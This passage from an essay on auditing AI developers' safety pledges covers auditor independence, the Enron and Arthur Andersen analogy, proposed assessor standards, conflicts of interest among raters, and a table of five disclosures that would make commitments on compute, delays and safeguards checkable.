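- Can it visit without notice and interview staff alone?
- Does the public get the full report, a summary, or only confirmation that an audit took place?
- What happens if the auditor finds that a company has failed?

The phrase "auditors or evaluators" could also cover very different arrangements. A company might claim to have kept its pledge by hosting six embedded researchers who are free to publish, or by commissioning a narrow review that it can suppress. California's and Europe's laws create some duties to disclose and answer questions, but they don't make every auditor hired under the accord a public inspector.

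### When the client pays

Financial auditing has had a similar problem for more than a century. Investors need someone independent to check a company's accounts, but the company pays the auditor. Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from a client it expects to keep for six years, and a critical report would raise the risk of losing that client by 20 percentage points. The report would then cost the firm an expected $6 million, more than a year's fees. Protecting its reputation gives the firm a reason to write the critical report anyway, but its reputation would suffer only later, and only if somebody discovered the mistake.

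Selling other services to the client makes the conflict worse. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting and other work for the American energy company Enron than from auditing it. Enron collapsed the next year. The United States responded by making a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, restricting the other services an auditor may sell to the same client, and creating a public board to inspect audit firms. The client still pays the auditor, but its managers have less control over the relationship.

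AI developers could adopt the same rules. These rules matter most for commercial firms such as Accenture, which Anthropic has also engaged as an evaluator, because consultancies often advise clients on using the products of the companies they might assess. A stronger remedy would be a common fund. Each developer would pay in according to its size, and an independent body would assign the auditors and pay them a fixed fee. No auditor could then win work by being lenient, although the body would need protection from the industry and politicians. With so few qualified evaluators, the body might also have little choice about whom to assign.

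Two groups have proposed standards for assessors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, favours graded levels of assurance. At the lowest level, an auditor has limited access, as in many current tests, while the highest level is meant to be strong enough to support a treaty between rival states. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has focused on the minimum independence, access and transparency that any third-party evaluation should have.

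The proposed minimum conditions help a reader decide whether to call a review independent at all. The October review would be a doubtful case because Anthropic could have vetoed it. The proposed levels help a reader decide how much to trust a review. The November study deserves more confidence than the October one because its researchers saw much more, but neither would satisfy a government that suspected the company of hiding a training run. METR conceded in 2025 that its review practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

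Cotra warns that it may be too early to focus on auditing. She thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should first produce much more evidence about what the risks are. Her argument is persuasive for a claim such as "our model is aligned", but much less so for a commitment to a share of compute or a date, which an auditor could check now if the company defined it properly.

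### Assessing the raters

People who rate developers from outside should meet the same conditions. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, also campaigns for limits on AI. A campaign group may grade harshly to support its case, or favour a company that endorses its proposals. SaferAI helped one company write its framework and later scored that company. METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, so it has some stake in their success. Journalists have interests too. Mother Jones disclosed in its article on METR that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

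Almost everyone who knows enough to assess AI safety has an opinion about it, so having one isn't a reason to reject a rating. A rating is more believable if someone with the opposite opinion could have reached the same result from the same evidence. A rater can help readers judge this by publishing its rubric before it starts, printing the company's reply, and correcting mistakes with a dated note. Raters who use only public documents don't need a company's permission, and anyone can repeat their work, but they lack the access that evaluators inside the companies have to bargain for. An assessor who relies on both can compare the findings of a critic who has no access to lose with those of an insider who has seen the records.

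### Five disclosures

A developer could make its numbers and its policies much easier to check by disclosing five things about each commitment. The table shows these five things for a share of compute, a delay and a written safeguard.

| Disclosure | Share of compute | Delay | Written safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator | All the compute the company used in the period | All training runs planned for the period, and how many it delayed | All models the rule covers, and how many it was applied to |
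| Baseline date | The safety share on a date before the announcement | The planned start, from a document that predates the decision | The practice in force before the rule, and since when |
| Definition of safety work | Projects included, with dual-purpose work listed separately | Work that may continue during the delay | What counts as a sufficient safeguard |
| Change log | Every change to the figure or its definition | Every new date and the reason for it | Every changed clause, with the old wording |
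| Signed confirmation | An outsider has checked the usage records | An outsider has seen the original plan | An outsider has examined decisions made under the rule |

For Anthropic's delay, the log would record the November start date, the research that continued and any later change to the January date. For OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence, most entries would be blank until the company specified a limit, so readers would see that there was nothing yet to audit. If OpenAI later adopted a limit, the log would show when, and whether the company relaxed it as a model approached it.

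Some of these details are secret for good reasons, and a company could share them only with the outside assessor who signs the assessment. The published assessment might then describe a delay as "at least six weeks, measured from a plan dated before the decision". It should name the assessor and state who chose and paid them, which records and staff they had access to, and whether the company withheld or redacted anything that mattered to the conclusion. Assessors should also be free to publish that they could not confirm a figure.
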